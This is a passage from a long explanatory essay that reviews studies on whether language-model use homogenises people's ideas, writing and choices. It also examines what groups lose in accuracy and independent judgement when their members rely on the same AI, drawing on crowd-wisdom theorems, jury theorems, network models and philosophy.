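An option that an AI answer only mentions might well get less interest than the new option did in this experiment. The researchers had the AI describe how each path could turn out well, so participants heard a version of themselves praise the new option. The control group got no new suggestion and no such conversation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of learning about an option from the effect of hearing somebody recommend it. Across the study, people who changed their minds also reported weaker intentions to follow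 through, and the researchers didn't check what they did later.

In Choi's pilot study, the nine people who had to use AI wrote about more perspectives on a company's product defect than the 20 who didn't have to. Three coders, who didn't know which group an answer came from, counted perspectives such as the customer's, the employee's or the regulator's. They didn't count repeated mentions or proposed actions, so a longer answer didn't automatically score higher.

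Choi asked everyone who was allowed to use AI to write in their own words and not paste in its replies. But a person could reword a perspective from the AI's list without much thought, and the coders would still count it. Scores also varied nearly three times as much among the people who had to use AI as in the group without AI, so a few people may account for much of the gap.

The number of counterarguments did not rise significantly (1.47 without AI, 1.96 with it). Choi suggests the dilemma may be the reason, because the case for telling customers about the defect was so strong that there were few good arguments against it. A question that divides people more evenly, such as who should pay for the flood defences, would be a better test.

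Evidence from everyday use agrees with these two experiments but is harder to interpret. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) interpret earlier findings as consistent with a link between using language models and exploring more. Such a link doesn't show that AI caused the exploring, because curious people may both explore more and use AI more.

Studies may disagree partly because only some participants had thought about the problem on their own first. The young adults in Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment had named two options before the AI suggested a third, so they already had ideas to add to, as did the business students in Bond and colleagues' study. Melumad and Yun's participants went straight to the tool, and the designers in the fixation studies began with somebody else's example. But these studies differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.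 Experiments that vary when people get AI help offer a better test.

Expertise should help people notice when an AI answer leaves out an option, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A hydrologist who reads a flood briefing with no mention of upstream storage will probably notice the omission, while a newcomer has nothing to check the briefing against. Messeri and Crockett expect scientists to be at greater risk when they use AI outside their own field, where they can't tell when a result is too good to be true. However, the mechanics who overlooked missing causes of car trouble were experts in that subject.

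In experiments that Payne, Bettman and Johnson published in 1988, people with little time first worked faster, then looked at less of the information, and finally switched to simpler ways of choosing. A councillor with five minutes before a meeting might get through more options with an AI summary than with a list of links, because she would never have opened the links. Melumad and Yun's participants had no deadline, so their results may not apply to her. But the participants with AI summaries could have used the time they saved to look further, and they chose to stop sooner.

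## Whether people who use the same systems come to think alike

Ten councillors who read the same AI briefing could all come away with the same two options in mind, but still argue about it and vote differently. The full headline of Nature's *Bland new world* (2026), a feature on researchers' worries about AI and culture, is a question about whether AI is "making us all think the same". The relevant studies measure several different things, which reports often treat as one.

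Suppose some residents of the flooded town have the same chatbot polish their letters to the council. The letters may open and close in the same way even though one asks for a wall and another for upstream storage, so similar wording doesn't guarantee similar ideas. Other residents might propose the same storage scheme in quite different words. And people who have all heard of the same five options can still disagree about which is best, so similar ideas don't guarantee similar opinions or choices.

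### The argument that AI makes people more alike

Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani make the broadest case that language models homogenise how people write and think. They called an early draft of their paper a review, but *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* published it in 2026 as an opinion article. It has elements of both, since it brings together other people's studies and argues from them, without reporting a new experiment. The University of Southern California's announcement, Grimmett's *AI may be making us think and write more alike*, also calls it an opinion paper, but opens by stating as fact that chatbots are standardising how people speak, write and think.

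The argument is that AI models tend to produce common patterns, and that people who use them pick up some of their phrases, framings and ways of reasoning. Hundreds of millions of people now use a handful of these models, so this tendency affects a great deal of writing and problem-solving.

Schools, textbooks and search engines also give many people the same material. Sourati and colleagues answer that people have to work through what a textbook teaches and fit it to what they already know, so the result is partly their own, while a language model can give them the finished reasoning.

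They accept that some uniformity is useful, because it helps people understand each other and work together, and because a standard written language can protect people from prejudice against their dialect.

Their evidence is strongest for language. When people use a model to polish Reddit posts, news articles or personal essays, the texts become more alike in complexity, and it gets harder to tell the author's age, gender, politics or personality from the writing.

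Much of Sourati and colleagues' evidence on perspectives and reasoning concerns the models. In one study, GPT-3.5 answered questionnaires about values 1,000 times, and its answers varied far less than those of people from different cultures. In another, GPT-4o took four times as long to learn to classify some vehicles when it reasoned step by step, because it kept applying a general rule to the exceptions. People become more alike only if they adopt what the models produce, and these studies didn't test whether they do. Sourati and colleagues list the long-term effects on people as an open question, because researchers haven't followed users for long enough.

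### Wording can change without ideas

Cong and Zhu (2025), in *Divergent LLM Adoption and Heterogeneous Convergence Paths in Research Writing*, trained language models to recognise text that ChatGPT had revised, and applied them to more than 627,000 academic papers. Use of AI differed widely between disciplines, between junior and senior researchers, and between native and non-native speakers of English, but writing styles converged as it spread. This doesn't show that the research itself became more alike, since a physicist who writes in her third language can end up sounding like her colleagues without changing her experiment.

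In *The Creative Link Between Words and Ideas is Weakening*, Moon, Kushlev and colleagues compared personal statements that 372,793 college applicants wrote before and after ChatGPT's release in 2022. After the release, the vocabulary became more varied but the ideas became less varied, both within each essay and between applicants. For example, one applicant might write that her grandmother's illness "kindled" an interest in medicine and another that it "ignited" one. A program that counts words would treat these as different, even though the idea is the same.

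People who judged the essays seem to have made a similar mistake. They rated the later essays as more creative because of their richer vocabulary. They did so even when they considered many essays together, which should have made repeated ideas easier to notice.

Comparing essays written before and after 2022 can't isolate the effect of ChatGPT, because other things changed too. In June 2023, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions, which may have changed what some applicants chose to write about. Moon and colleagues therefore ran three controlled experiments, in which using AI produced the same combination of varied words and similar ideas. So AI can cause the pattern, but the experiments don't show how much of the change in real essays it caused.

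### Better ideas that resemble each other

In the best-known experiment on ideas, reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write eight-sentence stories. Some wrote on their own, while others could get up to five three-sentence story ideas from a language model. Independent readers then rated the stories, and a program measured how similar they were. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East later described the design.

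Readers found the stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable when the writers had AI ideas, and less creative writers gained the most. Stories by writers who could draw on up to five AI ideas scored 8.1% higher for novelty. But the stories also became more alike. Those by writers who could get just one AI idea were 10.7% more similar to each other than those by writers who had no help. The model is now several generations old, but the problem doesn't depend on the quality of its ideas. Each writer did better by accepting help, and the loss of variety was visible only across the whole collection.

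Brainstorming is closer to the council's task than storytelling is. In a set of experiments, Lee and Chung found that ChatGPT helped people come up with more creative ideas for everyday problems. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) looked at the same ideas as a group and found that those from people who had used ChatGPT were generally less varied.

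This study included the toy-design task in which only 6% of the ChatGPT ideas were unique. Participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan, and nine ChatGPT users independently named theirs "Build-a-Breeze Castle". An idea counted as unique only if it didn't overlap with anyone else's, so the other 94% could have fallen into several groups of similar toys, not just one.

De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, pooled 19 studies that compared people working with AI to people working without it. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports a small average effect of 0.334 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve and we drew one at random from each group, the AI-assisted score would show more similarity about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if AI made no difference.

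Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, explains that the effect was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as how to improve public transport, and weaker for very open tasks, such as listing creative uses for a paperclip. A defined problem has fewer sensible answers, and a model will suggest the obvious ones to everybody. Deciding what a town should do about its floods is much more like the transport problem than the paperclip task.

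Another meta-analysis, *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025), found a much larger loss. It pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants and found that the diversity of ideas fell by 0.86 standard deviations with AI, although people produced work that was more creative than they did without it. Both analyses found a loss of diversity, but the difference in size suggests that the result depends heavily on which studies researchers include and how those studies measure diversity.

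In most of these experiments, everyone in the AI group used the same model. People who use different companies' chatbots might think less alike, though perhaps not by much, because different models also give similar answers.

### When AI ideas made a group more varied

Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*. In their experiment, more than 800 people from over 40 countries thought of creative uses for everyday objects, such as a tyre, a shoe or a bottle. They saw some example ideas before typing each of their own.

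In the control condition, all the examples came from earlier participants. In the other conditions, the researchers mixed in a few or many ideas from ChatGPT, sometimes labeled as such. Each person's answer then became an example for the next people in the same condition, so the conditions developed separately.

Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people's own ideas varied more when the examples they saw included many AI ideas, and that this variety also grew faster as the experiment went on. Including only a few AI ideas did not have this effect. A program trained to imitate human ratings did not rate people's ideas as any more original. Labelling the AI ideas made no overall difference.

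The results may differ partly because people encountered the AI in different ways. Participants in this experiment couldn't ask ChatGPT for help. They saw its ideas in passing, with no instruction to use them, and had to come up with an answer themselves. Doshi and Hauser's writers received AI ideas as starting points for the story they were about to write, so they had a good reason to build on them. Ashkinaze and colleagues argue that people often see AI output without asking for it in everyday life, because many more people read such text than produce it.

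The experiments also used different control groups. Doshi and Hauser compared writers who had AI ideas with writers who were given no ideas. In Ashkinaze and colleagues' experiment, the control group saw other people's ideas, which can make a group repetitive even without AI.

Suppose the flooded town puts up a noticeboard where each resident reads the latest few suggestions before adding one. If the first few are about walls, the next resident may suggest a higher wall, and the one after that a wall with a footpath. A chatbot's list pinned to the board might include flood doors and upstream storage, and prompt some residents to suggest things other than walls. But if residents would otherwise have thought about the problem alone, the same list could make their suggestions more alike.

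The experiment didn't vary these two things separately, so it can't show which of them reversed the result. Its participants were also unusual, because the researchers recruited many of them through a newsletter for creative professionals and online forums about AI and writing. People who consider themselves creative might be more likely to depart from an example. The task also differs from planning for a flood, because a new use for a tyre only has to be different and doesn't have to work.

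The Institute for Ethics in AI at the Technical University of Munich (TUM IEAI) reports that Mei and colleagues (2025) found AI could add to a group's creativity without reducing its intellectual diversity. Bohren and colleagues (2024) found that AI matched people in the overall diversity of ideas, although people had the most unusual ones. However, the second finding is about ideas the AI produced, not how using AI affects people's ideas.

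### After people stop using it

If AI makes people's ideas similar only while they are using it, a council could restore variety by asking everyone to close the chatbot. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *When ChatGPT is gone*, tested whether variety returns when people stop using ChatGPT. Each day for a week, 61 university students did two creative tasks, listing unusual uses for an object and designing new features for a product. On days two to six, 31 used ChatGPT and 30 worked alone. Everyone worked alone on the first and last days, and again a month later, when they listed uses for a sponge.

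The help improved the students' ideas, but the advantage disappeared when they lost access. Their ideas also became more alike. The table gives the average similarity of the uses they listed, where 1 means identical.

| | Never used ChatGPT | Used ChatGPT on days 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (nobody uses it) | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Days 2 to 6, on average | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Day 7 (nobody uses it) | 0.33 | 0.36 |
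| Day 30 (nobody uses it) | 0.33 | 0.39 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the similarity persisted, but their figures show that most of it disappeared on the first day without ChatGPT, when the gap between the groups fell from about 0.13 to 0.03.

The gap of 0.06 a month later is harder to explain. If the students had picked up a habit from ChatGPT, we would expect it to fade over three weeks, but the gap doubled. A second measure, of how widely the ideas were spread on a map of meanings, showed no difference between the groups on day seven but a large one on day 30. The students might have forgotten everything but the most typical suggestions. With only one task and one object, we also can't rule out that the difference came from something about sponges or from which 31 students happened to be in the group.

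If the statistical test treated every pair of students as separate evidence, it would also overstate the certainty of the result. The 31 students form 465 pairs, but each student is in 30 of them, so one student with ordinary ideas makes many pairs look alike.

Liu and colleagues describe the later ideas as "AI-like". But they compared the students with each other, not with ChatGPT, so they can't tell whether the students were still drawing on its suggestions.

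De Rooij and Biskjaer's analysis also found signs that similarity carries over to later tasks, but Dolan reports that this finding rested on few studies and that the researchers consider it tentative. The evidence for a lasting effect is therefore much weaker than the evidence for similarity during use.

### When the AI makes the choice

People's choices can converge even if their ideas don't, because they can let an AI system choose for them. When Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues had a language model pick Facebook pages for people, personalisation kept users more distinct from one another but narrowed the range of topics within each person's choices.

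Ana reads mostly history, with some crime novels and the odd cookbook. Ben reads mostly about sport, with some crime novels and the odd travel book. Each wants ten books for the year. A generic agent has no information about them, so it gives both the same ten bestsellers from five genres. A personalised agent predicts that, for each book, Ana is most likely to choose history and Ben sport. If it always picks the most likely option, Ana gets ten history books and Ben gets ten about sport.

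| Who chooses | Genres each person reads | Books they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 3 | 1 |
| A generic agent | 5 | 10 |
| A personalised agent | 1 | 0 |

The personalised agent correctly identifies what people like most but mistakenly treats it as all they like. Ana sometimes chooses a cookbook, but a cookbook is never her most likely next choice, so the agent never picks one.

Real agents are less extreme, but the second study, in which people chose films, books and podcasts, showed much the same pattern. Compared with people's own choices, the generic agent's picks were far less distinctive, by 2.20 standard deviations, but came from a slightly wider range of genres. The personalised agent's picks were more distinctive than people's own, by 0.74, and more alike in content, by 0.18. They were spread across genres about as evenly as people's own picks. (With the Facebook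 pages, the generic agent had narrowed people's topics as well, so its effect on individual range isn't consistent.)

Matz and colleagues also found that picks became less distinctive and less varied when the agent chose items one at a time instead of all together. The same happened when a personalised agent learned from someone's choices of films, for example, instead of a general profile. With most of the personalised agents, people with unusually varied tastes were no more likely than anyone else to get a varied selection.

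The study also had people choose for themselves from the 150 items, shown in random order, in an order set by a generic version of ChatGPT, or in one set by a personalised version. Their choices were about equally distinctive and varied under all three orderings, apart from one small difference in distinctiveness. So the AI changed the outcome when it chose, but barely did when it only ordered the options. Order might matter more for flood defences. Most people know what films they like, but a councillor who has never had to choose between a wall and a storage scheme may rely more on the order in which she sees them.

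Matz and colleagues suggest that delegating choices could change who people become. Their studies measured what the agents picked, but not whether anyone watched the films or liked different ones afterwards. Ana might put up with a year of history books and then go back to choosing for herself.

### Moving opinions is not the same as bringing them together

Experiments have shown that AI can change people's opinions, but this doesn't necessarily make their opinions more alike. Suppose three residents rate the flood wall at 2, 5 and 8 out of ten. If an AI briefing raises every rating by one point, the ratings become 3, 6 and 9, which are as far apart as before. If it moves each rating halfway towards 6, they become 4, 5.5 and 7, and the gap between the highest and lowest halves. A study that reported only the average would show a rise of 1 point in the first case and 0.5 in the second, but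 not that the residents' views moved closer together only in the second.

In Shu and colleagues' study, the liberal history summary shifted the opinions of all three political groups by similar amounts, which would leave the groups about as far apart as before. The conservative summary had a clear effect only on conservatives, which could have spread opinions out.

Sourati and colleagues cite the writing-assistant experiment by Jakesch and colleagues as a sign that AI narrows people's perspectives. But the views of people with opposing assistants would tend to move apart. A whole population would converge this way only if most people used assistants that lean in the same direction, and the experiment didn't test whether they do.

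A more direct test would ask a large group for their views on an issue they disagree about, let half of them discuss it with the same chatbot, and then compare how much people still disagreed within each half. The researchers would need to choose the issue carefully, because convergence isn't always a sign of harm. For example, ten residents might all give up on dredging because they had learned that it wouldn't work.

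### Science as a real-world case

Scientists' publications show what they choose to work on, so researchers can use them to look for narrowing outside a laboratory. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to identify research that used AI among 41.3 million natural science papers. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't and received nearly five times as many citations. However, research that used AI covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics, and the scientists who worked on it engaged with each other 22% less.

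This resembles the story experiment, where individuals benefited but variety across the group fell. It also fits Messeri and Crockett's warning that scientists will do more of the research that AI tools make easy.

But "AI" in this study covers decades of machine learning, including programs that classify images or predict protein shapes. A biologist who uses one may move towards questions that come with large data sets, because the program needs them, even though she isn't asking it what to study. That would narrow the range of topics even if AI didn't influence how she thinks, so the result is weak evidence about whether people who consult the same chatbot pick up the same ideas from it.

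The direction of cause is also uncertain, because nobody assigned scientists to use AI at random. A field with plenty of data may attract both AI and a crowd of researchers, so its topics may have been close together before anyone there used AI. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may adopt new tools sooner and would have published more anyway. Comparing scientists within the same field and period removes some of these differences, but researchers can't adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

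A narrower range of topics among papers that use AI also doesn't prove that science as a whole covers less. If scientists use AI to write extra papers on popular topics while their colleagues keep working on rare ones, science still covers the rare topics. The overall range shrinks only if the popular work replaces the rare work, for example by taking its funding.

De Rooij and Biskjaer also found that other real-world work, including published essays and visual art, became slightly less varied after AI tools became common. As with the science data, other things changed over the same years. Dolan notes that few such studies exist.

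The evidence is strongest for similarity of ideas. Several experiments assigned people at random to work with or without AI, and on average the ideas of those who had help were more alike. This finding applies mainly to people who ask a model for help with a defined problem, and much less to people who just come across AI ideas. It is also well documented that writing styles become more alike, though vocabulary can become more varied at the same time. Studies show that AI can change people's opinions, but not yet that it brings those opinions closer together. Generic agents clearly make similar choices for different people, but finding out whether the people themselves come to choose alike would require measuring what they choose afterwards.

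## What a group loses when its members stop judging independently

People who get ideas from the same language model tend to have more similar ideas. That isn't necessarily a problem. A council deciding what to do about floods, for example, needs a sound decision, and differing opinions are useful only if they help it reach one.

An *independent judgement* is one whose errors other judges don't share, usually because the person formed it before seeing the others' judgements. When a group combines independent judgements, errors in opposite directions partly cancel out, but an error that everyone makes remains.

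### The error of a group

Suppose the river will peak 10 feet above its normal level in the next big flood, and the council asks two residents to guess the figure and relies on the average of their answers. One guesses 6 feet and the other 14. Each is wrong by 4 feet, but their average is right. Both then get an estimate of 8 feet from the same AI system and adopt it. Each resident is now wrong by only 2 feet, but the council's average, which was right before, is now wrong by 2 feet as well.

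The social scientist Scott Page calls the rule behind this the *diversity prediction theorem*:

group error = average individual error − diversity

Group error is the squared distance between the average estimate and the truth. Average individual error is the mean squared distance between individual estimates and the truth. Diversity is the variance of the estimates, which is their mean squared distance from the average estimate.

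| | Estimates | Average individual error | Diversity | Group error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before asking the AI | 6 and 14 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| After asking the AI | 8 and 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

*Individuals, Crowds, and the Network Dynamics of Belief Accuracy* (2024) applies the same rule to changes over time. The change in individual error equals the change in group error plus the change in diversity. In the example, individual error fell by 12 and diversity fell by 16, so group error rose by 4.

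The theorem is arithmetic that holds for any set of estimates, and *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) notes that the estimates need not be independent. It does not prove that more diversity makes a group more accurate, though people sometimes take it that way. Making estimates more diverse usually makes individuals less accurate as well. If the second resident had guessed 22 instead of 14, diversity would have risen from 16 to 64, but individual error would have risen from 16 to 80, and group error from 0 to 16. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) gives an example in which diversity more than triples and the group's squared error becomes over forty times larger.

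The theorem guarantees that a group's error is never greater than the average error of its members. But *Wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that the group can still be less accurate than most of its members, because a few very large errors can raise the average.

Adopting a shared answer can also help. If the residents had guessed 2 and 8, their average would have been wrong by 5 feet, and switching to the AI's 8 would have cut the error to 2 feet. When everybody adopts the AI's answer, the group becomes as accurate as the AI, so the council would have to compare the AI with the average of people's unaided answers to find out whether the group gains. An experiment that compares the AI only with individuals can miss a loss to the group.

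### How many judges a crowd is worth

The two guesses of 6 and 14 cancelled perfectly, which rarely happens. A standard formula from statistics shows how much cancelling to expect in a larger group. It assumes that n people are equally reliable, that their errors average out to zero over many questions, and that any two people's errors have the same correlation, r. The average of their answers is then as reliable as the average of this many independent judges:

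effective number of judges = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A group of 100 judges whose judgments have a correlation of 0.2 is worth about 4.8 independent judges, because 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.2) ≈ 4.8.

| Correlation of errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effective number can never exceed 1/r, however many people the council asks. With a correlation of 0.2 the limit is five, so asking 900 more residents after the first 100 would add almost nothing. Cutting the correlation to 0.05 would more than triple the effective number for those first 100.

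The experiments on whether AI makes people's ideas more similar don't give a value for r, because they measured similarity and not whether people made the same errors. Two residents may agree because both are right. A chatbot raises the correlation only if it replaces sources that differed more from person to person.

### Voting between two options

Many groups vote instead of averaging. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet considered votes between two options, one of them correct. He assumed that each voter has the same chance of being right, above one half, and that whether one voter is right doesn't affect the chance that another is. Under those conditions, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, with the probability approaching 100%. If each resident has a 60% chance of picking the better of two flood plans, the majority is right about 75% of the time in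 a group of 11 and about 98% of the time in a group of 101.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains why real voters rarely meet the second condition. A secret ballot stops people from influencing each other's votes, but their votes can still have common causes, such as the same witness reports, the same concepts or even a noisy, overheated room. If one voter is wrong, the evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other voters are more likely to be wrong too. An AI answer that everyone has read would be another common cause.

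Suppose such an answer points to the better flood plan 80% of the time. Each resident has a 70% chance of voting for the better plan when the answer points to it, and a 30% chance when it doesn't, so each is right 62% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3). If 101 residents were each right 62% of the time but relied on separate sources, their majority would be right about 99% of the time. With the shared answer, the majority is right only about 80% of the time, even with another thousand residents, because it almost always chooses the plan the answer favors.

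Dietrich and Spiekermann's version of the theorem, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives this limit exactly. As the group grows, its chance of being right approaches the chance that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the chance that they favour neither side.

These theorems apply only if one option is correct by a standard that doesn't depend on the vote. The question of which plan would keep more homes dry meets that condition. Philosophers disagree about whether there is a correct amount for a town to spend on keeping a few families in their homes.

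### What happens when people see each other's answers

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether people estimate less accurately when they can see others' answers. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked them six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student answered every question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, the students saw the group's average on two questions, everyone's individual answers on another two, and nothing on the rest.

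When students could see other people's answers, their estimates became much more alike and they became more confident, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The estimates also tended to shift so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range. The researchers scored each group from 0, if the truth lay outside the range of its 12 estimates, to 6, if half the estimates lay on either side of the truth. Seeing other answers lowered this score by about one point.

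The paper's title makes the result sound worse than it was, because the group's combined estimate was no less accurate and may have improved slightly. By Page's theorem, if diversity falls and group error stays the same, average individual error must fall too, so the students became more accurate on average. The harm was to anyone relying on the group for advice. A council that hears similar figures from 12 confident advisers may take their agreement as a sign of accuracy, even when the true figure lies outside their range.

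The feedback was also poor because it showed students the ordinary average, which a few enormous guesses could pull far too high. The ordinary average of the first estimates was too high on all six questions. For Switzerland's population density, it was 2,644 people per square kilometre, and the true figure was 184. Lorenz and colleagues therefore judged the groups by the geometric mean, which gives less weight to huge guesses and came to 132.

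Other researchers doubted that social influence generally fails to improve estimates. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) calls that finding surprising because Rowe, Wright and McColl had found in 2005 that people's estimates improved when they received statistics or arguments from a previous round.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) argue in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds* that the effect of social influence depends on who listens to whom. In a decentralised network, where everyone had the same number of contacts, influence made the group's average estimate more accurate. People whose first estimates were more accurate changed them less, which moved the average towards the truth. In a centralised network, where a few people had much more influence than the rest, the average moved towards those few people's estimates and was as likely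 to get worse as better.

In the flooded town, three residents guess that the river will peak at 10, 4 and 4 feet, an average of 6, when the true peak will be 10. The first has measured the marks left by old floods and keeps the same guess, while the other two move halfway to the average, to 5 feet. The new average is about 6.7, so their guesses are both closer together and more accurate. If those two had instead moved halfway towards a loud neighbour who insisted on 2 feet, they would have ended at 3, and the average would have fallen to about 5.3.

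Even a decentralised network doesn't guarantee improvement. When Becker ran a similar experiment with financial forecasts, individuals became more accurate but the group's average did not. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four data sets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on how people's first estimates are distributed as well as on the shape of the network.

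These experiments studied how people influence each other. A chatbot that a whole town consults resembles the central member of a centralised network, since everybody listens to it and its answer doesn't change in response to the residents' guesses. The town's accuracy would then depend heavily on the chatbot's. That could be good, because a chatbot with access to the flood records may have much more information than a loud neighbour.

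### When a group settles too early

Unlike a guess about the river's height, a decision about flood defences affects what people can learn later, because if no town builds upstream storage, nobody finds out how well it works.

*The communication structure of epistemic communities* (Zollman, 2007) studied this problem with a computer model of scientists who share results. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the model with doctors choosing between two drugs. The doctors know the old drug works half the time. The new one works 50.1% of the time, but they can't tell whether it is slightly better or slightly worse. Each doctor starts with a random opinion, gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, and updates her opinion using her own results and those of the doctors she is in touch with.

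Doctors who prescribe the old drug learn nothing about the new one. If the new drug happens to do badly at first and every doctor hears about it, they may all go back to the old drug, and then nobody will produce the evidence that could correct the mistake. In Zollman's simulations, doctors who all shared results reached agreement faster than doctors who each heard from only two neighbours, but they were more likely to agree on the worse drug. With fewer connections, a few doctors usually kept trying the new drug long enough to show that it was better.

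An AI system that reported every town's early results to every other town would connect the towns just as fully. If a freak storm overwhelmed the first storage scheme, the towns might all drop the idea at once.

However, Rosenstock and colleagues found that fewer connections help only when learning is very hard. With six doctors, the gap between the two networks was about 2% when the new drug worked 51% of the time, and almost zero when it worked 53% of the time or more. The gap was larger when each doctor treated fewer patients per round. The problem is more likely for towns because they have few floods to learn from, but less likely because a good plan is probably better than a bad one by much more than a tenth of a percentage point.

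Rosenstock and colleagues conclude that cutting communication is poor advice for real research communities. They have more confidence in another of Zollman's findings, that a community does better if its members disagree for a while. In *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2009), Zollman shows that either limited information or very firm starting beliefs can produce this temporary disagreement, but that with both together the group never agrees. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, also warn that any way of prolonging disagreement can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

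### Whether diversity beats ability

In *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004), Page and the economist Lu Hong make the bolder claim that a team of randomly chosen problem solvers did better than a team of the best individual performers.

The problem solvers were small programs that searched for the highest of 2,000 numbers arranged in a circle. Each program had three step lengths between 1 and 20. A program with steps of 12, 4 and 13 looked 12 places ahead and moved there if the number was higher, then looked 4 places ahead, and so on until none of its steps led to a higher number. In a team, another program could then continue from where the last one got stuck. A team of ten programs chosen at random from the 6,840 possible ones beat a team of the ten that did best alone.

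Hong and Page's explanation is that the best performers resemble one another. Similar programs tend to get stuck in the same places, and then none of them can improve on the others' results. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson repeated the simulation, her top ten did include 12-4-13 and 4-12-13, along with three arrangements of 6, 10 and 17.

Hong and Page also gave a theorem. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson (2014) corrects an error in it and considers the corrected version trivial. The theorem assumes that no program always succeeds alone, that whenever one program is stuck another can make progress, and that several copies of a program do no better than one.

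Thompson illustrates it with a die whose six faces stand for six programs, number 1 being the best. A random group of fifty throws will almost certainly include every program, and the assumptions guarantee that all six together find the answer. The "best fifty" are picked from 10,000 throws. Number 1 will come up far more than fifty times, so they are all copies of number 1 and get stuck wherever one copy does. The random fifty therefore do better, but only because they include both number 1 and the other five programs. Thompson objects that this has no bearing on hiring, because an employer can't hire fifty copies of the best applicant.

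She also tested whether diversity explained the simulation's results. By Hong and Page's measure, her teams with the most diversity possible did worse than a typical random team. She concludes that the simulation shows the value of randomness, which computer scientists had long known.

*Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) replies that Thompson's mathematical criticisms are wrong, misleading or irrelevant, and that she doesn't appreciate how social scientists use mathematics. It does find her point about randomness valuable. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* reports a replication and takes a middle position. Diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models don't reliably show when.

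Thompson's objection about copies has less force for AI than for people. A company can run fifty copies of its best model, and fifty residents can consult the same one. A model's answers vary from run to run, but the copies may well miss the same option.

### The value of judging for oneself

Some philosophers would see a loss if every resident accepted an AI system's advice about floods, even if that advice were always right. In his 1784 essay on enlightenment, Immanuel Kant criticised people who let a book replace their own understanding, a pastor replace their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that anyone who lets others choose his plan of life needs only an ape's ability to imitate. Mill also thought that people should hear opposing arguments from those who believe them, which an AI summary of the objections can't provide.

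One reason to judge for oneself is that it can bring understanding. In 2009 Alison Hills argued that a person can know that an action is wrong because somebody trustworthy told her so, without understanding why. Somebody who understands can explain the reasons in her own words and work out what follows in a similar case. Similarly, a councillor who knows only that flood storage is better than a wall has to ask again when a farmer refuses to sell his land. A councillor who understands the reasons can judge whether they still hold. Replying to arguments like Hills's, Paulina Sliwa argued in 2012 that seeking moral advice is often what a good person does when she is unsure. An AI system can explain its reasons, and a reader who follows them gains understanding too.

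Independent judgment also matters for responsibility. Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that a responsible person may learn from others only as a mathematician does, by following the argument and seeing for himself that it works. On this view, a councillor who votes to move a tenant out of her home should be able to give the tenant a reason that the councillor herself accepts, and the system's recommendation doesn't count as one.

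Joseph Raz, writing about political and other practical authority in the 1980s, held that a person normally has good reason to follow an authority if doing so makes her more likely to act on the reasons that already apply to her. But he accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly.

Other philosophers doubt that intellectual independence is a sensible ideal. John Hardwig argued in 1985 that nobody can check more than a fraction of what modern experts know, so a person who refused to rely on them would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Linda Zagzebski argued in 2012 that people who trust their own minds have reason to trust other people's, so deferring to someone more reliable can be an exercise of autonomy.

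Hardwig's argument is convincing when the question is how high the river will rise, since a councillor who ignored the hydrologists would do the job worse. It is much weaker on whether the town may move forty families to save money, because expertise about rivers doesn't settle what the town owes them. An AI recommendation can blur the two questions. If it calls the wall the best option, that judgment may rest partly on engineering and partly on an unstated view about who should bear the burden.

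### When agreement is no loss

Residents who all give up on dredging after reading a sound survey of the riverbed lose nothing by agreeing. Discussion can also lead people to agree for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how people who share their sources become more like one another, while each draws on a wider range of sources than before. The group then has less to gain from combining their votes, because each member has already combined much of the information.

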